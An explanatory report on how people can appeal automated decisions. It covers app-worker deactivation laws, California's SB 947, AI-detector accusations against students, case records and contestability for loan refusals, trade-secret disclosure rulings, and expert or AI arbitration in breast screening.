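A state law then moved these cases from Seattle's centre to a Driver Resource Center for all of Washington. The centre represents drivers and does not decide their cases. The Washington State Legislature's *WAC 296-128-99100* requires ride-hailing companies to agree an appeals process with the centre and the state labour department to approve the agreement. Companies may not fund or control the centre directly. Their money reaches it through a dedicated state fund, which is a sensible way to make them pay without letting them choose the recipient.

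In 2023, Uber signed an agreement, the first in the US, that gives its drivers in Washington state appeal rights. Drivers can use the process if they lose access to Uber for at least three days in a row. The driver and the company have 30 days to settle the dispute informally. After that, a third party can resolve it by deciding whether Uber had just cause, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement* (2023). Just cause is a standard from employment law that requires a fair reason and a fair process.

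Uber's driver appeal agreement with Washington state covers about 35,000 drivers but excludes deactivations for fraud, harassment, discrimination, assault and driving under the influence, according to GeekWire's *Uber inks first-in-the-nation deal with Washington state for driver appeal process*. The driver who took the detour could not use this appeal process if Uber called the detour fraud, and neither could drivers facing accusations like those in Amsterdam.

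Uber has good reasons to suspend a driver immediately after a report of assault, and it may want to keep some evidence confidential so that fraudsters don't learn how its software catches them. Neither justifies denying the driver an outside hearing afterwards, especially when a false accusation of fraud could also make it hard to find other work.

#### Seattle's law for delivery workers

A separate Seattle law has covered workers for large delivery apps since January 2025. The company must warn workers before most deactivations, share the records it relied on and offer an internal challenge. Workers have 90 days to file the challenge. They can sue once the company first responds, or 14 days after they submit the challenge, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. A company therefore cannot block a lawsuit by not replying.

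Until 31 May 2027, the city can check only whether a company followed certain procedures, such as sending a notice. From 1 June, it can also investigate whether the reason for a deactivation was permissible. Until then, a courier who received proper notice but was deactivated for an impermissible reason must sue, although the Fair Work Center, a local non-profit, may be able to help with a small claim.

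By March 2026, 249 workers had asked Seattle about its deactivation law. Officials had helped more than 30 get back onto their apps and had made companies run the process again in more than 20 instances, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026). These figures don't give a reinstatement rate, because some of the 249 workers may only have wanted information. The results are modest but encouraging, given that the office cannot yet question the companies' reasons. In March 2026, a federal appeals court refused to block the law, which Uber and Instacart had challenged.

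### Unions and works councils

Employees with a union may already have a better route than these app workers. Under many American union contracts, the union can take a dismissal to an arbitrator chosen jointly with the employer. The arbitrator decides whether there was just cause, and the ruling binds both sides. The same process applies whether a manager or a program first proposed the dismissal. But the union usually controls the case, so an employee it declines to support may have no hearing.

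German works councils, which employees elect, can act before anyone loses a job. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors staff. If they cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair can decide. The employer must also consult the council before each dismissal, but the council's objection does not normally prevent the dismissal. To challenge it, the employee still has to go to a labour court, usually within three weeks.

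Workers need both the conciliation board, which can settle how a system may operate for everyone, and an arbitrator, who usually decides one person's case. The Platform Work Directive supports system-wide settlements by letting workers' representatives consult an expert about new or substantially changed systems. Platforms with more than 250 workers in a country must pay the expert's reasonable costs.

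### California's human corroboration

California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It bars employers from disciplining or dismissing workers solely on the basis of an automated system. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must "direct a human to corroborate the decision", according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it.

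The Act does not require the reviewer to come from outside the employer, or even from another department. CDF Labor Law (2026), an employers' law firm, expects a manager or someone in human resources to do the review. The employee receives a notice after the decision and can ask for a description of the data the system used, but has no right under the Act to a second review.

The reviewer can also corroborate the output with the data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer because a faulty scanner logged two idle hours a day. A manager who opens the same log will see the same two hours and might conclude that the system was right. Checking the packer's finished orders would have exposed the fault, but the final law only permits such a check and does not require it. An earlier version, which the California Legislature analysed, required "an independent investigation"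 as well as supporting information, but the enacted text drops that phrase.

The earlier version of the Act also covered deactivation from apps. The final one protects only employees, so it leaves out most of California's app-based drivers, who work as independent contractors. Lawmakers also removed a provision letting workers sue, so the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor has to enforce the Act. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

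Its enforcement rules are stronger than that penalty suggests. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system in a dismissal, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the Act. The commissioner can also order temporary relief during an investigation, which could help the packer before months of lost pay build up, if the commissioner takes the case.

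| Route | Who reviews the decision? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | The platform, then whatever impartial body each country provides | Most countries have not adopted it |
| Washington State, ride-hailing | A third party, if informal talks fail | Excludes fraud and several other accusations |
| Seattle, delivery apps | The company, then a court | The city cannot examine reasons until June 2027 |
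| Union arbitration | An arbitrator both sides choose | Needs a union contract and usually the union's support |
| California, SB 947 | Someone the employer directs | No right to a second review |

### Students accused of using AI

Universities use software such as Turnitin's detector to estimate how much of an essay a chatbot wrote. Unlike a plagiarism checker, which can point to a copied source, a detector gives a score based on patterns in the writing, so the student has no source to compare with the essay to show that the score is wrong.

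Even when a detector has a low rate of false alarms, many of the students it flags may be innocent. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and catches three quarters of those that a chatbot wrote. In a course where 20 of 1,000 essays came from a chatbot, it flags 15 of them and about 10 honest ones, so 40% of the accused are innocent. If 200 essays came from a chatbot, it flags 150 of them and 8 honest ones, so only 5% of the accused are innocent. A flag is much weaker evidence in the first case, and the university may not know how many essays came from a chatbot.

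#### The Office of the Independent Adjudicator

In England and Wales, a student who has finished the university's own appeals can normally complain within 12 months to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The service is free to students. Universities pay for it through subscriptions, but they must belong to the scheme and cannot choose another adjudicator. The OIA received 3,613 complaints in 2024, most of them unrelated to AI.

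The Higher Education Act 2004, which set up the scheme, bars the OIA from considering matters of academic judgment, so it cannot re-mark an essay. It checks whether the university followed its own procedures and whether the decision was reasonable. If not, it can recommend a new hearing or another remedy. Its recommendations do not legally bind universities, though they almost always comply.

Whether a student used a chatbot is partly a question of fact, which makes it hard to separate from academic judgment. An examiner uses academic judgment in deciding that an essay is far more sophisticated than the student's earlier work, but a detector's score is not academic judgment because no academic formed it. The OIA can therefore ask what the score meant, whether the student had a chance to answer it and whether the university considered drafts or notes. It expects the university to prove the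 misconduct, so if a panel tells a student to disprove the score, the OIA can correct that mistake.

The OIA published summaries of several AI complaints in July 2025. It upheld some and rejected others, depending largely on how fairly the university had handled the evidence. The summaries illustrate its approach, but they are too few and selective to give a meaningful overturn rate.

#### Australia's National Student Ombudsman

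Australia opened a similar service, the National Student Ombudsman, in February 2025 as part of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office. It can investigate whether a university acted unreasonably or unfairly, including in a misconduct case. It too must leave academic judgement to the university, and it makes recommendations instead of binding decisions. Public money pays for the office, so it depends less on universities than the OIA does.

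Students at Australian Catholic University had good reason to want an outside check. The university said it dismissed about a quarter of its misconduct referrals in 2024 after investigating them, and it stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025. The dismissals show that internal review can clear students, but not how many of the remaining students were guilty.

#### Can an ombudsman examine the detector?

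Both ombudsmen can examine how a university used a detector much more easily than the detector itself. They can ask whether staff knew its limits, followed the vendor's advice and looked for other evidence. Neither exists to test commercial software, and the OIA has authority over universities, not Turnitin. The Australian office has stronger legal powers to demand information, which might reach a vendor, but the documents would be of limited use without someone to interpret them. A European court hearing a courier's case under the Platform Work Directive is better placed to examine the software, at least where the platform built it and therefore controls the evidence.

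An ombudsman can protect many students by refusing to accept an AI-detection score as sufficient proof, without having to test the detector. A careful university will then look for other evidence, such as the essay's editing history, or ask the student to explain the argument in person. But a less careful one might rely instead on an examiner's impression that the prose sounds like a chatbot's. That impression could be just as unreliable as the score, and the university can more plausibly call it academic judgment, which an ombudsman may not overrule.

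## What must an outside adjudicator be able to see?

An outside adjudicator needs enough of the case record to reconstruct the decision, including the score, the cut-off and whatever a human reviewer saw and did. An explanation of the model helps but cannot replace that record, because it rarely shows whether the model was right about a particular person. A company may have good reasons to keep some of this material from the public, or even from the person appealing, but those reasons don't justify withholding it from the adjudicator.

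### The contents of a case record

Marta, an invented applicant, asks her bank for €8,000 to replace her van. The bank's model estimates an 88% chance that she will repay. The bank lends only above 90%, so it refuses, and an employee confirms the refusal. The table lists what the bank should keep and, for each item, an example of an error it might reveal. A real case would seldom contain more than one or two of these errors.

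| Item | Marta's record | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Input data and source | An unpaid debt, from a court register | Wrong data: the debtor is another woman with the same name |
| Output and score | 88% | Wrong data: the model's own log says 98% |
| Threshold | 90% | Wrong rule: the bank's policy sets 85% for loans under €10,000 |
| System version | Version 4 | Unreliable prediction: the bank later withdrew version 4 because it underrated self-employed people |
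| Rule applied | Gaps in employment lower the score | Unfair criterion: the bank counts maternity leave as a gap |
| Human review | The employee saw only the score and confirmed it in 40 seconds | Unreliable prediction: nobody compared it with her bank statements |
| Similar cases | Results for 50 applicants with nearly the same figures | Unfair criterion: applicants from a richer postcode got loans |

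The source of each piece of data matters because Marta never gave the bank the court entry and may not know it exists. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that applicants usually know only the data they entered themselves.

If the bank has stored version 4, the adjudicator can ask it to run the case again. A result other than 88% would mean that something in the record is missing or wrong. The bank can then remove the debt and run the case once more. If the score rises to 93%, the bank should lend, and it could object only by questioning the model it relied on. Neither run is possible if the bank has kept only the newest version.

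The bank should also record the human review as it happens, since an employee asked about it months later will probably have to guess. Thornhill's comment on Colorado's rules, published by Contestability, separates the factors that produced a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. The debt lowered Marta's score, but the bank refused her because the score fell below 90%. She could challenge the score by proving that the debt isn't hers, and the refusal by showing that the employee was free to consider other evidence and looked at none.

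### Why an explanation of the model may not be enough

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, the 2026 paper by Freiesleben and colleagues, starts with the bank's goal of lending to people who will repay. The bank cannot know in advance who they are, so it sets a threshold, τ, and aims to lend whenever p(x), the probability of repayment given the applicant's data, is above τ. It doesn't know p(x) either, so it uses a model's estimate.

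A refusal can therefore be wrong in two senses. It may misjudge what Marta's data warrant, because p(x) is above 90%, or it may follow correctly from her data and still turn away someone who would have repaid. The paper calls these epistemic and normative contestability, and adds two weaker levels.

| Level, strongest first | What the person can show | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision gets the facts wrong: she would have repaid | Relevant evidence that the model left out |
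| Epistemic contestability | The decision gets her data wrong: they justify a loan | Incorrect inputs, or comparable models that disagree |
| "Somewhere" contestability | The model decides wrongly for her or for someone with similar data | A counterfactual that conflicts with common sense |
| "Somewhere" inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for her or someone similar, perhaps without changing any decision | A factor that pushes the score the wrong way |

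Evidence for the top level is seldom conclusive, since nobody can observe whether Marta would have repaid a loan she never received. The usual explanations cover only the bottom two levels, even if they conflict with common sense and common sense is correct.

One of the paper's examples shows why. A model trained on records of 1,000 German loan applicants refused someone who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for 38 more should not make anyone a safer borrower, so either the refusal or the approval is a mistake. If the approval is the mistake, the refusal was right, and correcting the model would not help the applicant.

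The researchers had let this model grow without limit, and it was right only 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70%. A bank's model should be less erratic, but the same ambiguity would arise whenever an explanation looked absurd.

### What counterfactuals can support

Huang and Grote are more hopeful about one kind of complaint. If an employer's model would have offered Kenji an interview had he been white, that alone may give him grounds to demand that the employer revoke the rejection. This is consistent with the argument about the German loans, because Kenji's complaint is that race should not count at all, and it would stand even if the model had predicted his performance correctly.

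Other discrimination complaints need more evidence. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs, and employers' software rejected him after personality tests. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still have to connect the result to his condition and show that the condition did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with an identical counterfactual might have none.

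Finding the right counterfactual can also take many attempts. A model might reject a black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept a white man with the same qualifications. Testing race and sex separately would miss this. Three characteristics, each with one alternative, give seven combinations to test, and ten characteristics give 1,023.

Counterfactuals are an inefficient tool for finding mistakes in the data. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank tells her that a larger deposit would have changed the result, she learns nothing about the error, but she would spot it at once if the bank showed her its figures.

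A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about an unusual person. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He could use the counterfactual "if you were not vegan" to contest the prediction, but only if he or someone helping him knows enough medicine.

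Huang and Grote would let people put several of their own questions to the model, with a caseworker's help. Huang and Grote accept a limit on the number, because someone who asks enough questions may be able to copy the model or infer private data about other people. An adjudicator with a duty of confidentiality could safely have a much higher limit than Marta could.

### When equally accurate models disagree

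Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose the same development process could have given Marta's bank any of five equally accurate models. Their estimates of her chance of repaying are 86%, 88%, 89%, 91% and 93%, and the bank happens to use the model that gives 88%. With a threshold of 90%, the bank would refuse her using three of the models and approve her using the other two.

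Freiesleben and colleagues show what follows, provided the data about Marta are correct and the bank has no good reason to prefer its own model.

- If her data justify a loan, the three refusing models are wrong, which is 60% of the group.
- If her data justify a refusal, the two approving models are wrong, which is 40%.

The models split 3/5 to 2/5 on Marta, so at least 40% of them are wrong about her, whatever the right answer is. In general, the minimum share of models that are wrong is the smaller of the two shares.

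That figure estimates the minimum chance that a model drawn at random from all those the bank might have trained would decide Marta's case wrongly. It is not the chance that this refusal is wrong. If her data justify a refusal, the bank's model was right, and the two models that would have approved her were wrong.

The paper treats such a split as grounds for reversing the decision. For a loan that seems too strong, because the split gives the bank no better reason to approve Marta than to refuse her. But the split does mean the bank cannot defend the refusal just by pointing to its model, so the adjudicator should look at other evidence, such as her bank statements. If five comparable detectors split three to two on whether a student cheated, however, the university should drop the accusation unless it has other evidence, because it has to prove its case.

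Five models are also too few for a reliable estimate. If all the models the bank might have trained would split evenly, the true minimum would be 50%, but samples of five would average about 31%. A single sample can also give too high a figure. If only one model in ten would approve Marta, a sample of five would split three to two against her about 7% of the time.

Training more models helps, and takes little computing power for an ordinary credit model, though not for a very large one. The paper also recommends choosing the models at random, without looking at the applicant's data. Otherwise the bank or Marta's expert could pick models that favor their own side.

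The bank could reply by averaging the five estimates, which gives 89.4%, still a refusal. If it did this for every applicant, Marta could no longer complain that her result depended on which model the bank happened to pick. She could still point out that 89.4% is very close to the cutoff, which is a good reason for a person to read her file.

### Computational argumentation

Some researchers propose building systems whose reasoning people can dispute one step at a time. In computational argumentation, a decision is a network of arguments that support or attack one another, and each link has a weight.

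Suppose "lend to Marta" starts with a score of 0.5, and the bank lends if the final score is above 0.5. Her steady income supports the loan with a force of 0.4, and an old debt counts against it with a force of 0.6. One standard formula subtracts the opposing force from the supporting force and adds half the result to the starting score. The final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6) = 0.4, so the bank refuses. Marta argues that the debt is too old to matter so much. If the adjudicator halves the debt's weight, its force falls to 0.3, the final score rises to 0.55 and the bank lends.

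*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that works out how to change the weights to reach a chosen result. That could show an adjudicator which weight the dispute depends on. It does not show that the new weights are right, since the algorithm starts from the result someone wants. Yin and colleagues tested it only on artificial networks, and few banks' models consist of arguments. Some neural networks can be redescribed in this form, with each artificial neuron as an argument, but Marta could hardly argue about what weight a neuron should have.

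### Trade secrets and other people's data

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much a company must reveal in a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. A phone company had refused the contract to a customer, known as CK, after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet assessed her credit automatically. But the information the agency then gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

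A court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated with the same rule during the six months before and after hers.

In February 2025 the EU Court ruled, without adopting the list, that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Vienna court could decide that it was enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

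That last suggestion describes a counterfactual, so an explanation can satisfy the law without showing whether the decision about CK was wrong. She does have separate rights to see and check her data, and to obtain the credit profile that the phone company used.

The part of the ruling on secrecy is more useful to an adjudicator. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The EU Court was interpreting the law for the judges in Vienna, so it did not itself order the agency to give CK its formula.

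#### Spain's BOSCO ruling

Spain's supreme court ordered a much wider disclosure to Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government. The case concerned BOSCO, a government program that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. The electricity supplier enters an applicant's details and learns whether the household meets the requirements. If it doesn't, BOSCO gives no reasons, and the applicant has no other way to find them out. Civio says it showed that BOSCO had denied the discount to people entitled to it (*The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code validating electricity*, 2024).

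Civio asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council told the ministry to release a technical description and test results, but not the code. In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Tribunal Supremo ordered the state to give Civio the code as well. The court held that a description of what BOSCO was meant to do was not enough, because nobody could use it to check exactly whether the program's instructions followed the law.

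The government had argued that attackers could study the code for weaknesses and reach tax and social security records. The judges accepted that security matters but held that a general claim of greater vulnerability could not justify secrecy, and noted that open code can also make a program safer. They said access to code may sometimes be necessary, but did not require every public body to publish it. Civio, which won the case, was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025 and planned to spend 2026 enforcing the ruling.

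The judgment would not help Marta much, because it rests on a right to information held by public authorities, and her bank is a private company. Source code is also most informative when a program applies fixed legal rules. The code for a machine-learning model might show how the bank trained it, but probably not why Marta scored 88%. An adjudicator would learn more by running the model with different inputs.

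#### Confidential inspection

A middle course is to let a few people examine the material under a duty of secrecy. The EU's trade secrets directive allows this in lawsuits over stolen secrets. Judges can limit access to documents and hearings to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and both sides' lawyers.

An appeal body could borrow the idea. Marta would get her own data, the score, the threshold and a plain explanation. The adjudicator and a representative for Marta who had promised secrecy could also inspect the model and the records of similar applicants, with their names removed. Without that representative, nobody would be there to contradict what the bank told the adjudicator about its model.

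When inspection is confidential, Marta has to accept conclusions drawn from evidence she can't see, and other customers may never hear about a fault that also affected them. That is tolerable when a private lender has a real secret to protect, but much harder to accept for a program like BOSCO, which applies public law and can repeat an error in every similar case.

### Who loses when the record is missing?

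The burden of proof determines who loses when evidence is missing. Suppose the bank has deleted the source of the debt entry. If Marta has to prove that the entry is wrong, she may lose because of the bank's deletion. If the bank has to prove that it was right to refuse her, it loses, which gives it a reason to keep better records.

In the BOSCO case, a lower court faulted Civio for not disproving the security risks. The court relied on a report by an official whose unit ran BOSCO, so Civio had to rebut claims about a program it could not inspect. The Tribunal Supremo found that the risks had not been described well enough to justify secrecy. The English presumption that computers work had put Horizon defendants in a similar position, with far worse consequences.

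A reasonable rule would divide the burden between Marta and the bank. Marta would first have to raise a specific doubt, such as a debt she does not recognise or an absurd counterfactual. The bank would then have to produce the record and justify its refusal. This spares the bank a technical inquiry into every complaint without requiring Marta to prove something only the bank can know.

It is less obvious what should happen if the bank cannot produce the record. Default decisions against platforms usually restore a post or an account, which the platform can remove again. Granting Marta the €8,000 loan by default could harm her as well as the bank if she cannot repay it. A better remedy would be to make the bank decide again within a few days, without using the score. Where an organisation is demanding money or accusing someone of misconduct, the person should normally win if the record is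 missing, because the organisation is making the claim.

### How much should the adjudicator defer?

The standard of review determines how readily an adjudicator may replace a decision. Suppose Marta can win only by showing that the bank acted unreasonably in relying on its model. The model is wrong in only 500 of every 10,000 refusals, so relying on it looks reasonable, and all 500 people wrongly refused would lose if they appealed. None of them had disputed that the model is good on average, but their appeals would establish only that it is, without correcting their own refusals.

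An adjudicator who decides afresh avoids this, but only if they have other evidence. The Spanish government argued that BOSCO was merely a tool and that courts could still judge whether each decision was lawful. That is partly true, because payslips can show whether a household's income is below the legal limit without anyone seeing the code. But no document can establish whether Marta will repay. If the adjudicator sees only her score, they will probably reach the same decision as the bank.

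The adjudicator should still defer to the bank on how much risk to take, and should not impose a threshold of 85% just because they would prefer it. But they can decide afresh whether the debt was Marta's, whether the bank applied its own threshold, and whether her bank statements outweigh the prediction. This fits the approach of Freiesleben and colleagues, who hold decision-makers to the standards they have chosen. That approach does not help if the standard itself is unfair. If the bank deliberately counts maternity leave as a gap in employment, the adjudicator can correct that only if they have the authority to apply discrimination law as well as the bank's policy.

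## Should a specialist, a lay panel or another AI hear the dispute?

Who should hear the dispute depends on what the two sides disagree about. A doctor can say whether Ruth needs a nursing home, but a lending expert has no special authority on whether Marta's bank should count maternity leave against her. Another AI system can help check a decision, but people should be able to appeal its ruling to a human.

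### Facts, judgements and values

Marta's appeal could involve three kinds of dispute. The first is about technical fact, such as whether the unpaid debt belongs to her or to a namesake. Anyone who can read the court register and the bank's logs should reach the same answer. The second is about professional judgement, since two experienced lenders could reasonably disagree on whether her bank statements outweigh a score of 88%. The third is about values, such as whether maternity leave should lower anyone's score, unless discrimination law has already settled it.

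People can dispute either the facts or the norms behind a decision, as Diakopoulos's distinction between explanations and justifications suggests. Professional judgement involves both. A doctor deciding whether Ruth's care is medically necessary has to interpret her notes and apply a standard.

| Dispute | Question in Ruth's case | Who is competent? | What might the wrong reviewer do? |
|---|---|---|---|
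| Technical fact | Did the program count her dead husband as a carer? | Someone who can check the records and rerun the program | A doctor might assume that the data were right |
| Professional judgement | Can she recover safely at home? | A clinician who treats similar patients | A data scientist might check only that the program is accurate on average |
| Contested values | How much risk should patients bear to keep costs down? | A legislature, a court or a panel that represents those affected | A surgeon might present a personal preference as medical opinion |

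Washington State already splits health insurance disputes this way. Under the Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 284-43A-060 Expert reviewers*, clinicians decide the medical questions, and a contract specialist must join them if the case depends on what the policy means. But everyone else on the panel must be a health care provider. If Ruth argued that a program had misread her records, a software expert could not sit as a reviewer, though the panel could presumably ask one for advice.

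A lay panel is most useful for disputes about values, and it should settle them for everyone in the same position. If one panel lets the bank count maternity leave and another forbids it a week later, two women with identical records get different answers. It would be better for a panel to set the rule and for individual adjudicators to apply it. A panel can also combine different kinds of knowledge. Britain's employment tribunals, for example, can seat a judge alongside people with experience of representing employers and workers.

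### Matching doctors to patients

Independent medical review is a well-established way to send disputes to specialists. Washington requires each clinical reviewer to be an expert in treating the patient's condition, normally with five years' experience of similar patients. Complex cases can go to several reviewers, and the review organisation should avoid panels that might tie. In 2012, California's law required only that reviewers be knowledgeable about the condition. One reviewer decided whether care was medically necessary, while three voted on treatments that the insurer had called experimental.

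There is little evidence on how well review organisations follow such rules. Kelch and Kuhns (2012) examined nearly 12,000 cases in *Ten Years of California’s Independent Medical Review Process*. They found that a geriatric psychiatrist had reviewed the treatment of a child under ten with bulimia, and a hand surgeon had reviewed an adolescent's treatment for gender identity disorder. Maximus, which supplied the reviewers, replied that these specialists had multiple certifications. Kelch and Kuhns thought such obvious mismatches were exceptional, but did not calculate a rate. In its *Independent Medical Review Checkup*, Conduent also complains of mismatches in California's workers' compensation reviews, but it sells the kind of review that these panels can overturn.

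The insurer's choice of words could also determine who heard the case. If it refused Botox for migraine as experimental, three reviewers had to find scientific evidence that Botox was likely to work better than standard treatment, whereas a single reviewer could approve the same injections under a more relaxed test if the insurer called them medically unnecessary. State regulators could reclassify a case but generally kept the insurer's label. An appeal body should classify disputes itself so that the organisation under challenge cannot choose who hears the appeal.

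#### Specialists who disagree

A reviewer from the right specialty can still reason badly. *A Critical Examination of Independent Medical Review Decision-making for Cardiovascular Procedures* (2023) examined 159 California cases from 2015 to 2020. Fewer than a quarter of the reviews cited any evidence, although the state required it. Just over a third conflicted with professional guidelines or published research, mainly because reviewers recommended invasive procedures before the patient had tried gentler treatment. So outside experts can be too generous to patients as well as too strict.

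Experts also disagree with one another. Brooks, Sio and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Review Organization and Proton Therapy*, studied appeals over an expensive form of radiotherapy. In New York, one review organisation sided with patients in 27% of 137 cases, while the other two did so in 59% of 159. The organisations may have received different mixes of cases, but a gap this large suggests that a patient's chances depended partly on which of them got the file. Reviewers on the same panel sometimes disagreed about the same data. One would approve the treatment because it spared healthy tissue, and another would refuse it because the alternative did not exceed published radiation limits. (Several of the researchers work at centres that provide proton therapy or have an interest in seeing insurers cover it.)

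A shared standard can solve this problem, but adding reviewers to each case does not. In the early 2000s, Californian insurers and reviewers disagreed about who should have weight-loss surgery, and appeals rose from 27 in 2001 to 91 in 2003. That year the state regulator brought insurers and surgeons together to discuss the evidence, and a national body of physicians published a treatment protocol in 2005. Appeals then settled at around 40 a year. Kelch and Kuhns attribute the fall to a combination of appeal rulings, new research and pressure from the regulator, so the meeting alone may not explain it.

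### When a radiologist and an AI disagree

Breast screening provides better evidence on how experts handle disagreements with AI, because later cancers show who was right. In Britain, two people normally read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, other readers arbitrate. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want to recall her.

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with Google's AI in old cases from two London centres. Some of the researchers work for Google. They included 45,602 women and knew which had developed cancer over roughly the next three years. Pairs of readers then arbitrated the cases as they would in a clinic, but their decisions did not affect anyone's care.

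The arbitrators rejected most of the AI's false alarms, overruling it in 2,307 (74%) of the 3,124 arbitrated cases in which it had wrongly recalled a woman. But they also overruled 93 correct recalls. In 80 of these cases, the original readers had missed the cancer too, and doctors found it only when symptoms appeared or at the next screening.

The study's detection rates imply that the AI flagged about 105 of these later cancers, so the arbitrators rejected roughly three quarters of its correct warnings about them. They rejected almost the same share of false alarms, so they apparently had little ability to tell correct warnings from false ones for the cancers that were hardest to see.

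It would be unfair to blame only the arbitrators for this. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of these the AI had flagged the right woman but marked the wrong place. The AI also did not compare a woman's mammogram with her earlier ones, whereas the arbitrators often could. If they saw a harmless-looking mark that had not changed in three years, they had a sensible reason to ignore the warning. And 93% of all the cases they read involved no cancer.

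#### Trusting a colleague more than the software

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of nearly 55,000 women, compared how radiologists treated warnings from AI and from colleagues. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, but 14.2% of those flagged by just one radiologist. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist.

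Those percentages alone might mean only that the radiologists were stricter with the AI and recalled just its clearest cases. But strictness cannot explain why its warnings also led to more cancers overall:

- Of 1,000 women flagged only by the AI, the radiologists recalled 46 and about 10 had cancer.
- Of 1,000 women flagged by one radiologist, they recalled 142 and about 5 had cancer.

The AI's warnings therefore led to about twice as many cancer diagnoses per flag, even though the radiologists acted on them a third as often. The radiologists may have missed further cancers among the women they did not recall, but only longer follow-up can show whether they did. The researchers say distrust may not be why the radiologists acted on the AI's warnings less often, because the AI might pick up signs that are less obvious to a radiologist.

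Scepticism about AI decisions is sometimes justified. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI raised false alarms for 28.5% of women without cancer, compared with an average of 15.5% for radiologists. The final decisions were also less accurate when the AI read first. General trust or distrust of AI is little help to an arbitrator, who needs to know how well the particular system performs.

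#### Expertise without independence

These arbitrators add expertise, but they are not outside adjudicators, since they usually belong to the same hospital or screening service as the original readers. This matters less than it would at an insurer, because a screening service gains little from missing a cancer. Still, when the arbitrators reject an AI warning about a woman, she will not normally hear about it, so she cannot ask anyone else to review the decision.

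### When is an expert worth the cost?

Replacing a reader with AI saves work and creates disputes. In the London study, the number of human readings fell by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 22% at one centre and 142% at the other. Someone has to decide which cases deserve an expert's time. A simple rule is to escalate a case when the harm the expert can expect to prevent exceeds the cost of the review:

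**chance of error × share of errors the expert catches × harm > cost of review**

Suppose a wrong refusal costs someone $5,000, the expert catches 80% of errors and a review costs $150. Reviewing a wrong refusal would prevent 0.80 × $5,000 = $4,000 of harm on average. The review is worth paying for when the chance that the refusal is wrong is above 150 ÷ 4,000, or 3.75%.

Real medical reviews cost more. From January 2026, California pays $726 for an ordinary review by one doctor and $2,607 for one by three, according to the *Notice of Rate Changes for Independent Medical Reviews* (2025) from DMHC, the state's managed care regulator. With the same harm and catch rate, hiring the single reviewer is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above 18%. If the harm is $50,000, that threshold falls below 2%.

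Three reviewers are harder to justify than one. If each catches 80% of errors independently, a majority of them will catch about 90%. When an error would cause $50,000 of harm, the extra $1,881 is worth spending only if the chance of error is above 39%. A chance that high is plausible for a hard case, given that state reviewers overturn nearly half of the denials they see. But doctors who trained on the same textbooks will make some of the same mistakes, so the benefit of a panel is probably smaller than this estimate.

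#### What the rule leaves out

Experts also overturn correct decisions, as the London arbitrators did 93 times. If the expert in the $150 example wrongly changes 2% of correct decisions, and each of these mistakes also costs $5,000, the threshold rises from 3.75% to about 6.1%.

The catch rate also depends on whether the expert has seen the AI's answer. In a study of 60 mammograms reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), radiologists reading without AI found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, while those who used the AI found only 39%. At those rates, the threshold would be 4.2% for an expert who works without the AI's answer and 7.7% for one who has seen it. An appeal body can therefore get more for its money by asking experts to form a view before they see the system's output. They can look at it afterwards to work out what went wrong.

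The outside adjudicator or a regulator should also set the figure for harm, and that figure should include the patient's losses. An insurer that counted only its own losses would have little reason to escalate a dispute.

#### When the system is wrong about its own confidence

The rule needs an estimate of the chance of error, and often the only one available is the system's own. Some screening researchers already rely on such estimates. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes an arrangement in which the AI decides alone when it is confident, and two radiologists read the rest.

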